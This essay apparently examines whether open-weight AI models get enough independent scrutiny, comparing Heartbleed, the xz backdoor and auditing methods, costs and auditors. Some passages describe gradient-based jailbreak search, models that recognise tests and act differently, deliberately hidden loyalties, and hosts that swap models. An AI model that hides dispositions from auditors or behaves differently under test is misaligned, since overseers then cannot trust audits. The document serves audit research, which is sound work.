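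The fix also spread unevenly. Almost two months later, 3 percent of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Sites whose keys might have leaked needed new ones, but only 10 percent of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates in the following month. Of those that did, 14 percent kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless. Openness probably helped people fix the bug, but it is hard to credit it with detection when the bug had been in public code for two years.

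### Were the eyes absent?

Raymond's explanation was that "there weren't any eyeballs" on this code. Marquess also defended the adage, stressing the word "enough". Phipps says that people have to look at the code and understand what they see. Datamation objects that this defence is circular.

The objection would be fair if the missed bug were the only evidence that few people were looking, but anyone could have counted OpenSSL's developers and unresolved issues before Heartbleed came to light. The defence can also be tested, because if the problem was a lack of scrutiny, more scrutiny should uncover many more old flaws.

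The money to try this came quickly. On 24 April 2014 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and related projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for open-source software that the internet depends on. Thirteen firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit, and other donations paid for two more developers. From July, a core team member had to review and approve every change to OpenSSL. By December the project had grown from two main developers to fifteen members.

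Walden compared the project before and after:

| | Before Heartbleed | After Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|
| People who contributed code | 51 in 197 months | 554 in 68 months |
| Changes they made | 11,905 | 13,238 |
| Vulnerabilities reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–2016, 7 in 2017–2019 |
| Average severity, out of 10 | 5.6 | 5.3 in 2014–2016, 4.2 in 2017–2019 |

Of the 91 vulnerabilities reported from 2014 to 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were already in the public code, which strongly supports the view that hardly anyone had been examining it. This does not show that having many contributors solved the problem, because 331 of the 554 later contributors made only a single change, and paid staff, compulsory review and better tools all arrived at about the same time.

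Walden concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is a poor measure of security, because a small number may mean only that nobody has put much effort into finding them. Judged by vulnerabilities reported per year, OpenSSL looked far safer before Heartbleed than just after it. Likewise, an open-weight model with no known alignment faults may be sound, or it may have a serious fault that nobody has looked hard enough to find, as OpenSSL did in 2013.

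### Tools and money

Two days after the disclosure, the Columbia computer scientist Steven Bellovin argued against the idea that open-source software is inherently more secure. In *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (Bellovin, 2014), he wrote that code becomes safer only if "people really look", using automated tools as well as their own eyes. He also called for careful design and review by people trained in security, and said most programmers lack that training.

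Tools would have helped only if they were the right ones. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, went through the common kinds and found that most would have missed the bug:

- Static analysis tools examine code without running it. The well-known commercial ones could not follow OpenSSL's tangled code well enough. Wheeler found one existing tool, CQual++, that could detect Heartbleed without special settings.
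- Fuzzers bombard a program with semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. Reading too much memory, unlike writing too much, rarely causes a crash.
- Ordinary test suites mostly check that correct input produces correct output, and the heartbeat passed that test.
- Coverage tools show which lines of code the tests have run. They cannot point to a check that nobody wrote.

One combination of testing tools would have caught Heartbleed, which went unnoticed in public code for two years. AddressSanitizer, a free tool released in 2012, makes a program crash whenever it reads memory it should not. In 2015 the security researcher Hanno Böck used it with a fuzzer called american fuzzy lop and found Heartbleed automatically in six hours on modest hardware. Böck cautioned that the fuzzer had been much harder to use a year earlier.

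AddressSanitizer can do this because reading past the end of a block of memory is an error in any program. Nobody has an equally general rule for telling bad weights from good ones, so this part of the lesson applies poorly to AI models.

Someone also has to run the tools and act on the results. Walden found that between 2006 and January 2009, OpenSSL's developers recorded fixes for problems reported by Coverity, a commercial static analysis tool. They did not mention the tool again until May 2014, a month after Heartbleed was disclosed. Coverity would have missed Heartbleed anyway, but the five-year gap suggests the team had no time to spare.

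After Heartbleed, fuzzing seems to have found many of the flaws in OpenSSL. Only sixteen of OpenSSL's vulnerability reports identify how the flaw was found, and all sixteen list fuzzing. People who use a fuzzer may be more likely to mention it than people who read code. Still, only one report credits the auditors the Core Infrastructure Initiative paid to examine the code, although they used fuzzing as well as reading the code and listed several possible flaws.

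Theo de Raadt, the founder of OpenBSD, blamed OpenSSL's design. OpenSSL managed memory in its own way to gain speed, which he said bypassed protections that would have stopped attacks like Heartbleed. Experts disagreed about what the memory code did. Two researchers first reported that it would have hidden Heartbleed from tools like AddressSanitizer, but Wheeler and another researcher read the code and concluded that it would not have. Wheeler thinks the confusion shows that the code was too complicated. Publishing a program makes it only partly open to inspection if specialists who know roughly where to look can still misread it.

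The explanation that best fits Heartbleed is a lack of reviewers, money and tools. Money is the most basic of the three because it pays for people's time and for running the tools. Phipps warns that money helps only if it leads to more developers writing and testing code, and he would rather companies that depend on OpenSSL hire experts to work on it.

### The xz Utils backdoor

Heartbleed was an honest mistake, but in 2024 a contributor to xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools found in most versions of Linux, introduced a vulnerability on purpose. This person had spent a long time earning the project's trust and used it to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into computers running the software. An engineer found the backdoor by chance, before it had reached most users, when he investigated why something on his system was running a little slowly.

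Defenders of open source can fairly say that an outsider's freedom to investigate stopped a very serious attack. But he was investigating a symptom, and he might have had no reason to look if the backdoor had run slightly faster.

The case is worse for the many-eyes argument than Heartbleed in one respect. Whether a reader spots an accidental bug depends on luck and skill, but someone planting a flaw can study how others review the code and make the flaw as hard to find as possible. The attacker was also one of the people trusted to look after the project, so any count of those people would have included the attacker. This matters for claims that an AI model has no hidden loyalties, because anyone who planted one would presumably have tried to hide it from auditors.

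### Twelve more flaws in OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026, after more than a decade of reform, the OpenSSL project published twelve vulnerabilities, more than in a typical year between 2017 and 2019. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits all twelve to researchers at the security firm AISLE, one jointly with someone from another company. AISLE attributes the discoveries to its AI system and dates some of the flaws to 1998. OpenSSL's list names only people and doesn't include their methods or when each flaw was introduced.

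The list does give the affected versions, which set a minimum age for the flaws. Three were already in version 1.0.2, released in January 2015, and four more were in version 1.1.1, from September 2018. These seven went undetected through years of compulsory review and regular fuzzing. Evidently, OpenSSL still had old flaws for a better method to find, even though reports had fallen after 2016.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that Heartbleed happened only because too few people were reviewing the code. By then, OpenSSL had paid developers, outside auditors and the attention of much of the security profession. Arguing that it still had too few reviewers would be circular.

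There is also a more favourable reading. OpenSSL rated ten of the twelve flaws as low in severity, including the seven oldest, and several were in parts that few people use, such as a timestamp protocol. That is roughly what one would expect if earlier scrutiny had removed the most dangerous old flaws and left those in code that is dull to check. Anderson's remark that volunteers find testing boring applies here, and an AI system can check the dull code as thoroughly as the rest.

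The two more serious flaws were newer. The one rated high affects version 3.0 and later, so it entered the code after the reforms. When OpenSSL read a certain kind of encrypted message, it copied a value from the message into a fixed-size space without checking that the value would fit. In the flaw rated moderate, the code also failed to check a length, which it took from a file. Nearly twelve years after Heartbleed, a well-funded team with compulsory review had again missed a well-known kind of mistake.

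Because the code was open, AISLE's researchers could examine it without asking anyone, and they wrote the fixes for four of the flaws and helped with a fifth. A company could run a similar system on its own closed code, but outsiders would have to trust its account of the results. Attackers can also run such systems on open code, which makes it more important that defenders search first and that users install the fixes quickly.

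For software, the number of people reading the code may come to matter less than whether someone independent pays to have a capable machine read it. Some researchers hope AI agents will examine AI models in the same way.

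## What released weights let an outsider check

AISLE's researchers could search OpenSSL because they had its source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a file of numbers that nobody can read that way, but they can still run many tests that a chat window doesn't allow. How much outsiders can learn about alignment from those tests depends on what else the developer has released and on whether people are using the model that was tested.

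### What weights add to a chat window

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with white-box access can attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. The table lists these uses and some simpler ones, with a question each one helps answer.

| What an outsider can do with the weights | A question this helps to answer |
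|---|---|
| Read the model's internal activity | When the model states something false, did it have the correct information? |
| Change the internal activity | Does the model still behave well when nothing inside it signals that it is under test? |
| Fine-tune the model | Did safety training remove a harmful skill, or only teach the model to refuse? |
| Write the start of the model's answer | How does it continue after "The instruction I am supposed to hide is"? |
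| Have it continue any text, outside the chat format | What does it write about AI systems when nobody addresses it as an assistant? |
| Run it as often as they like | Does it misbehave in one conversation out of 100,000? |
| Keep a fixed copy | Does another researcher get the same result a year later? |

To read a model's internal activity, a researcher usually starts by running the model on a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones, recording the numbers it computes at some layer, and looking for a pattern that separates the two sets. If the "false" pattern turns up when the model gives a user a wrong answer, the model probably had the right information. But the pattern might track some other difference between the two sets, such as odd wording. To check, the researcher can subtract the pattern while the model is running and see whether its answers change.

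Outsiders can share tools for this work. François and colleagues give the example of Gemma Scope, which splits the internal activity of Google's open Gemma 2 models into features that people can often interpret.

Weights also make attacks more efficient. Training uses calculus to work out how each weight should change to make a given output more likely. An attacker with the weights can do the same calculation for the input to find which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, while someone at a chat window has to guess. An auditor can use this method to search for prompts that bring out hidden behaviour, but has to know roughly what behaviour to look for.

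Unlimited queries matter most for rare faults. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n test conversations all look fine is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for n readers all missing a bug. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, bringing that chance down to 5 percent takes about 300,000 conversations with no misbehavior. A person typing one conversation a minute, eight hours a day, would need 625 days. Someone with the weights needs only computing time, and the developer can't watch or block the tests. But if the model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, more tests won't reveal the fault unless one of them contains that phrase.

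A fixed copy lets researchers check each other's work, which is difficult with a commercial service that the developer may update or withdraw. Exact repetition still takes some care. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a test in which an open Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs, even with random sampling switched off. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Unlike customers of a service, researchers who run the weights themselves can control the batch size.

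Developers can offer some of these powers without releasing the weights, as OpenAI does with fine-tuning, but they then decide who gets them and for how long. More access also doesn't always improve an audit. In *AuditBench* (2026), AI agents searching for planted behaviours did best with black-box tools.

### Why weights are not source code

The most obvious difference is that weights are harder to read than source code. Neel Mehta could work out what each line of OpenSSL he went through did, but a single weight has no meaning on its own and contributes to an enormous number of unrelated outputs. An auditor therefore studies a model much as an experimental biologist studies an organism, changing something, measuring what happens and trying to infer what is going on inside.

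Outsiders who could read every line of a model's source code would still be unable to predict what the model does, because its behaviour depends on its weights. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) compares the code to a building's blueprint and the weights to the furniture that determines how people use the building.

People also tend to agree more easily on what counts as a software bug than on what counts as misalignment. The heartbeat standard required a computer to silently discard any request whose stated length was too large. OpenSSL didn't, so Heartbleed was clearly a bug once someone had noticed it. There is often no such test for misalignment. If a model warmly praises a user's mediocre poem, one auditor may see tact and another a small dishonesty, even if they agree on every fact about the weights. A developer's model spec narrows the disagreement by setting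 out what the developer intended, but it relies on general words such as "honest", its rules can conflict, and critics may think the spec itself is wrong.

Specific alignment claims are easier to test than vague ones. An auditor who suspects that a model is secretly loyal to a company can swap that company's name for a competitor's in thousands of otherwise identical questions and see whether the advice changes. For vague claims, having more auditors may just produce more opinions. Raymond's argument that debugging works in parallel depends on others being able to confirm a bug that one person reports.

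Outsiders can rarely find the cause of a disposition from the weights alone, as with the model that overuses "delve". Bugs in source code are easier to trace, because somebody who finds one can usually see why the program goes wrong, and the project's history often shows who wrote the line and when. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even white-box access, in the sense auditors commonly use, typically leaves out the training data. If a model describes some politician too favorably, the reason might be the balance of its training text, the tastes of the people who rated its answers, or a deliberate choice by someone at the company. These causes would call for very different responses, but the weights might look much the same in each case.

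Released weights might therefore seem more like a compiled program than like source code. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, which a computer can run but people can barely read. In this comparison, the training data and training code are the source, and training is the compiling. A company that releases only weights has released a compiled program, which is not open source. The comparison is right on an important point, since outsiders receive the product without what went into it. Compiled programs can also be usefully tested, as when Codenomicon found Heartbleed without needing the source.

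The comparison between weights and a compiled program fails when somebody wants to change the model. A programmer who wants to change a compiled program nearly always edits the source and compiles it again. People who want to change a model usually fine-tune its weights, and developers do this themselves because training again from the beginning would be very expensive. Weights are therefore much more useful to an outsider than a compiled program would be.

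In another respect, the comparison with compiled software makes weights seem easier to inspect than they are. A company that keeps its source code secret can still read it, but nobody, including the developer, has a readable version of a language model. Reading the training text, though possible in principle, does not show what the model learned from it. Reverse engineers can also recover a compiled program's exact instructions, while researchers have no equally dependable method for weights.

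### The other components

Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open:

- computing power
- data
- source code
- weights
- system prompts, the instructions an operator gives the model before the user's message
- operational controls and records, such as filters and logs
- the application that people use
- the people who build the system

They complain that policy debates reduce all this to a single question about weights.

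Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair at night. The training data would show whether the system was trained on enough examples of night scenes, wheelchair users and people with darker skin. With the weights, experts could test whether it gives some pedestrians lower priority. The logs might show whether it failed to detect her, misclassified her as a shadow or braked too late. An investigator with only the weights could stage similar scenes and perhaps reproduce the failure, but would not know what the system had detected that night.

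Data can reveal faults that nobody would find by studying a model. For example, researchers found child sexual abuse material in image datasets. Published data still may not give a full explanation, because developers use smaller models to decide which material to keep, and Nobel and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot inspect those models.

Pythia, a family of language models that the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023, shows how much more outsiders can learn when they have the training data. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained them on the same public text in the same order and published 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. A researcher who notices a behavior in the finished model can find out when it appeared and what text the model had been trained on by then.

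EleutherAI's researchers also used the snapshots to test whether pronouns in the training text contributed to gender bias. They went back to an earlier point in training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining training text, and trained the models again from there. The retrained models showed less gender bias on standard tests. With only the finished weights, the researchers could have measured the bias but could not have run this experiment.

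Pythia is a limited precedent for checking alignment claims. Its models are tiny by 2026 standards, and EleutherAI did not train them to act as assistants, so they have few of the dispositions that such claims are about.

### The released model and the one in use

The second premise of the many-eyes argument is that outsiders inspect the model people are subject to. For most users, that model is one part of a service that also includes a system prompt, filters, memory and tools such as web search. Nobel and colleagues write that two systems with identical weights can behave very differently because of what surrounds the weights.

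System prompts can drastically change a model's behavior. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, updated the prompt of its chatbot Grok with an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". An audit of the weights a month earlier could have found that Grok was capable of this, but only if the auditor had thought to try a similar instruction. According to Nobel and colleagues, Anthropic and xAI publish their system prompts, while OpenAI and Google keep theirs private.

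Safety also depends on a model's tools, because a model that only writes text can do less harm than the same model with access to someone's email. François and colleagues, who favour openness, say that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model.

This gives ordinary black-box testing an advantage, since someone who tests the finished service tests the prompt, the filters and the weights together. But the results cover only the inputs that the auditor tried, and some models can tell a test from real use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore goes too far when it argues that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice.

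Privileged access to a closed model can create the same mismatch. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards off and warns that the results do not show how the models perform with the safeguards on, as in public use.

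### Whether a service runs the weights it names

Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that a model's name does not prove which weights a company is running. The company may store the weights at lower precision to save memory, fine-tune them, add safety filters, rewrite users' prompts or send some requests to a related model.

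Published weights let an outsider check whether a service is running the model it claims to offer, because the outsider can run a reference copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested whether answers from a service and answers from the official weights could plausibly have come from the same model. It applied the test to 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and eleven gave answers that did not match Meta's weights. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) reports that all six third-party services it examined differed from the official one, although the test could not identify what had changed.

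Parikh's results from October 2026 look more reassuring. He asked 94 models for one-word answers to prompts like "Name a smell." Models mostly give the same answers, but each has a few unusual ones that it repeats. Forty answers identified the right model among the 94 in 92.5 percent of trials. In an audit that cost $7.20 in total, Parikh then tested 96 services offering 13 open models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One that claimed to run Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. Another appeared to be the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two cases remained unresolved.

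Parikh measured something different from what Gao and colleagues measured. Parikh's method finds the known model that a service most resembles, so a slightly altered version still passes. Of the 92 services that passed, 18 gave answers that differed detectably from those of other companies running the same model. Some of these differences came from settings. Of 15 services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had the model reason before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did so about a third of the time. Someone who audits the model with reasoning on may learn little about a service that turns it off.

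A dishonest company could also answer most requests with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this. The auditor runs the official weights on each answer and calculates how surprising the answer would be if that model had written it. Honest companies use different settings, which can make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test first corrects for any shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

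In 13 of 16 set-ups, 200 requests costing less than 16 cents gave the test at least a 69 percent chance of catching a company that swapped one answer in ten. The test wrongly flagged honest services in at most 7 percent of audits. It did badly when the substitute was an earlier Qwen model of the same size, running on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. Even when that model supplied a quarter of the answers, the test caught the swap only 7 percent of the time.

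Hidden prompts complicate all these tests. Companies bill by the token, so a bill for more input tokens than the customer sent probably means someone added text. *AgentProv* (2026) found signs of this at five of nine services, and the test by Gao and colleagues rejected all five. According to Parikh, *AgentProv* also found that an added prompt makes that test reject the genuine model 67 percent of the time. Such a rejection is a false alarm for a customer checking whether the company swapped the model, but a useful warning for someone relying on an audit of the weights, since the Grok case shows how much a prompt can change a model's behavior.

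Token counts can also show that text has been added to a prompt on a closed model. Parikh sent Grok 4.7 a one-line question that counted as 12 tokens on GPT-4o, and he was billed for 1,247. Most of the extra text was identical each time, but he could not see what it contained or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

These methods would probably miss a small, targeted change. A company could fine-tune an open model to recommend its own products, and the model would still name smells exactly as before. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses special hardware that can prove which model it is running, though this involves trade-offs in security and speed, and companies would have to adopt it. People who download the weights and run them themselves have a simpler option, which is to compute a checksum (a short code derived from the whole file) and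 compare it with the checksum of the file the auditors used. Matching checksums show that the weights are the same. Users of a closed model can't do this, so they have to trust the developer's claim that the version in service is the one outside testers saw.

### The most capable models

The strongest models are closed, and some are unreleased. How long an open model takes to catch up depends on what is measured. On one general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by about three months, and Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

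The gap seems wider for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from multi-step simulated attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3 using an index from the research group Epoch AI. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as a Claude model from June.

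A few months can mean a large difference in ability. In one simulated 32-step attack, the US standards agency NIST found that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5.

AISI cautions that its July results cover only cyber skills, and neither AISI's tests nor Epoch's index measures alignment. The gap between open and closed models still matters for the many-eyes argument, because some worrying dispositions may appear only in more capable models. For example, a model has to be fairly sophisticated to recognise a test and behave differently during it. If such a disposition first appears in closed models, outsiders who study open ones will encounter it several months later, when many people may already be using the closed ones.

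Findings about an open model might also apply to a closed one from the same developer. Google says it builds its open Gemma models from the same research and technology as the closed Gemini, so a fault that comes from shared data or training methods could well appear in both. There is some evidence that faults carry over even between developers. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of an open model, Vicuna, to find strings of text that made it ignore its safety training. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. Vicuna's makers fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain the difference and suggests that models with similar training share more faults.

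A fault in Gemma is a good reason to test Gemini for it, but finding no fault in Gemma is much weaker evidence that Gemini has none, because Gemini may be larger, may have been fine-tuned differently, and runs with its own prompts and tools. The evidence is weakest for hidden loyalties, since a developer that deliberately gave its closed model a hidden loyalty would have little reason to put it in the version it publishes.

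## Who examines open-weight models

The third premise of the many-eyes argument is that enough competent, independent people examine open-weight models. The models' popularity is poor evidence for this premise.

### Downloading, using, benchmarking and auditing

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. But the same people may have downloaded it many times, and Casper and colleagues add that researchers often find it hard to track how people use open-weight models because the use is so spread out.

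Use in research is easier to measure because it leaves a written record. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 in which researchers used a language model rather than just mentioning one. Of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models, 44 percent used open-weight models. These papers mostly use the model as a tool, for instance to sort documents. The researchers would probably notice a fault that spoiled the sorting, but they have no reason to look for other faults.

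Among papers that used several model families, 87 percent included an open-weight one. Many of these papers benchmark models, giving them the same fixed questions and comparing their scores. Whether this counts as scrutiny of alignment depends on the questions. Measuring how often models agree with users' mistakes counts to some extent, unlike testing their mathematics, but it has the same limits as other black-box tests.

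An alignment audit is more open-ended. The auditor looks for hidden or unintended dispositions, often without knowing what they might be, and follows up whatever seems odd. Dunivin's figures do not count audits separately from other research. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, is closer to auditing, and most white-box audits depend on its methods. But a paper that explains how a model counts the letters in a word is not an audit either.

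### Which models researchers study

In 2024 most interpretability researchers were studying weak models even though stronger open ones existed. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) takes 184 papers from a survey of the field and compares the largest open-weight model in each by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25 percent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only models that scored below 40 percent. A small group studied models that scored 70 percent or more.

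Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had an incentive to find this gap because they were building a service to close it, and their papers came from a single survey, not a random sample. Later counts are consistent with their finding, however. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2026. Of these, 22,883 used at least one open-weight model, and the median size of those models was 8 billion weights. Models with 7 billion weights appeared in 12,198 papers, and models with 70 billion in 4,605.

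The strongest open models are much larger. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). That is 350 times the median. K3 came out too late to be included in either count. Earlier Kimi models were available, but Dunivin found one in only 19 of the 16,125 papers from 2026 that used a single model family. Kimi models appeared in 4.8 percent of the papers that used several families, compared with 62.1 percent for Alibaba's Qwen, which comes in many sizes.

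Some specialists work on much older models. *The Grammar of Transformers*, a 2026 review of research into what language models know about syntax, found that 30 percent of the results concerned BERT, a model released in 2018, and 58 percent concerned BERT or its variants. A more typical recent example is *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), the letter-counting study, which used models with 2 to 9 billion weights on a computer with one 48-gigabyte graphics card.

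Research that evaluates what AI can do also lags behind the best available models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that the median paper tested models about one generation behind, and that the gap was growing with each year of publication. Some delay is unavoidable because studies take time to run and publish.

Small models are sensible for developing methods because experiments on them are quick and need little compute. But an alignment claim is about a particular model, and an 8-billion-parameter model may lack the abilities that some worrying dispositions require.

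A few institutions do much of the work on large models. Dong and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini index, which is zero when every institution has an equal share and close to one when a single institution has nearly everything. In 2026 the index was 0.90 for open models with more than 70 billion weights and about 0.82 for those with up to 10 billion. Even for work on BERT and its contemporaries it is about 0.81, because some institutions publish far more than others. Against that baseline, the concentration in work on large models is noticeable but not extreme.

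### What it takes to run a large model

Suppose a university group wants to audit DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It has 1.6 trillion weights, according to Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Most of the weights take up four bits each, and some take up more. The whole file is about 960 gigabytes, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the makers of a free program for running models.

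The model uses only 49 billion of its weights to produce any one token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required. A part of the model called the router selects which groups of weights to use. The rental company Spheron explains that the router can select any group for any token, so all of them have to be in memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs has 640 gigabytes, which is too little, while one with eight of the newer H200s has 1,128.

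| Task | Memory needed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Study a model with 9 billion weights at 16 bits each | 18 GB | One 48 GB graphics card |
| Run DeepSeek V4 Pro as released | 960 GB | One server with eight H200s |
| Run it at 16 bits per weight | 3,485 GB | Four such servers |
| Fine-tune all its weights | About 25,600 GB | 23 such servers |

The 16-bit figure for DeepSeek is an estimate from Spheron's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro GPU Requirements*. The last row uses a common rule of thumb of 16 bytes per weight, because ordinary training has to store each weight, the direction in which to change it, and running averages of earlier changes. The real total would be somewhat higher.

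The cheapest hardware that could run a four-bit version rented for $26.56 an hour on Spheron's list, or about $19,000 for a month of continuous use. Once the model is loaded, recording its internal activity on a few hundred true and a few hundred false statements should take minutes, so a single probing experiment might fit into a four-hour rental costing about $106. But researchers seldom get a useful result from one experiment, and a project can easily last months as they try different layers, sets of statements and explanations.

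Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training a much smaller set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. This takes more memory than running the model, but far less hardware than the 23 servers in the table. *AuditBench* used adapters to plant hidden behaviours in a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on the largest open models as "prohibitively expensive for most academic labs". This seems too pessimistic for a single probe, at least at 2026 rental prices, but fair for a long project or for training new interpretability tools. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features, take a lot of GPU time to train. Researchers then often pay to have a closed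 commercial model describe what each feature means.

Engineering can be a bigger obstacle than the cost of renting hardware. When a model is spread over eight GPUs, the researcher's code has to find the relevant numbers across those chips and change them without breaking the calculation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues noted in 2024 that vLLM and similar programs, which generate text efficiently, gave users only black-box access.

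A group without such hardware can still query the model through a company that hosts it. Third-party hosting is one of the main effects of releasing weights, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. This hosting makes benchmarking cheap, but the group usually gives up the white-box access that was supposed to distinguish open models from closed ones.

### How many people could do it

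*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, across 67 active organisations. Most of these people don't audit models. The groups listed under interpretability have 122 people in total, and those listed under evaluations have 100.

These rough numbers come from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, followed by what the analysis calls "an intuitive guess". Readers objected that the figures for the big companies were too low, and one argued from past revisions that the total might need to rise by 50 to 100 percent. The analysis found that the field was growing by 21 percent a year, which would bring 600 people to about 730 in 2026.

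Even if the true total were 1,500, it would be far smaller than the number of people who work with these models. Dunivin counted about 45,000 papers from the first half of 2026 alone that used language models. Many researchers who use these models could learn to audit one, but experienced supervisors to teach them are scarce.

Specialists from one field may also miss faults that specialists from another know how to look for. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that research on AI safety and research on AI ethics were largely closed off from each other. Safety researchers tend to study deception and catastrophic risks, while ethics researchers study social bias and present harms.

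### Who the auditors work for

A good deal of public work on auditing comes from the large AI companies. A prominent example is *AuditBench*, which has eleven authors. Five worked at Anthropic, and five were in the Anthropic Fellows Program, through which the company supports outside researchers. The eleventh listed the University of Freiburg and MATS, a separate training programme for safety researchers. *AuditBench* tested auditing methods on versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen in which the team had planted behaviours, so it did not audit the models that Meta and Alibaba had released.

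Developers supply many of the tools too. Neuronpedia, a website that collects interpretability tools, features work by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Anthropic Fellows. Alibaba's contribution, Qwen Scope, is for examining Alibaba's own models, so an auditor who used only Qwen Scope would be relying on Alibaba's tool to check Alibaba's claims. But the site also has sparse autoencoders for Qwen models by researchers with no stated connection to Alibaba, such as David Chanin and Adam Karvonen, so auditors can compare the results.

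People also move between universities and companies. Samuel Marks was among the Northeastern University researchers behind NNsight and NDIF, and was at Anthropic by the time of *AuditBench*. A young researcher who hopes to make the same move has some reason not to embarrass a future employer, even if nobody asks for restraint.

There is clearly expertise outside the large companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts roughly 600 people, of whom 90, or 15 percent, are at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, though readers thought this part of the count was too low. The largest group, with 50 people, is the British government's AISI. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability for AI safety, has 27 authors, one of whom lists Anthropic as an affiliation. Most of the others are at universities and non-profits. However,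 writing a survey takes much less computing power than auditing a large model.

Company researchers can also be candid. *AuditBench* found in favour of black-box tools, an unflattering result for Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability. The team also released its models, training data and code, so anyone with the hardware can check the result without trusting the company.

This reply is good when the work is about methods or another company's model. Anthropic competes with Meta and Alibaba, so its staff have little reason to be lenient toward Llama or Qwen. They may instead be biased toward finding faults, because a serious fault in a popular open model could help a company that sells a closed one. As long as the weights are available, other people can correct for either bias by repeating the audit.

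Nationality raises a similar issue. Dunivin estimates that in 2026, among papers that used a single model family, 37 percent of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9 percent of those with no visible link to China. So the researchers who most often use the strongest open models tend to work in the same country as the developers. This hardly matters for most faults. But if people suspect that a model is secretly loyal to the Chinese government, they would reasonably want researchers elsewhere to examine it too, just as they would want researchers outside the United States to look for loyalty to the US government.

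### Shared computers

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) deals with the hardware problem by letting many researchers share one copy of a large model. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with the free program NNsight, which turns it into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF's servers. The servers perform these operations as the model runs and send back the results. Researchers do not have to load the model themselves, and their experiments do not interfere with one another.

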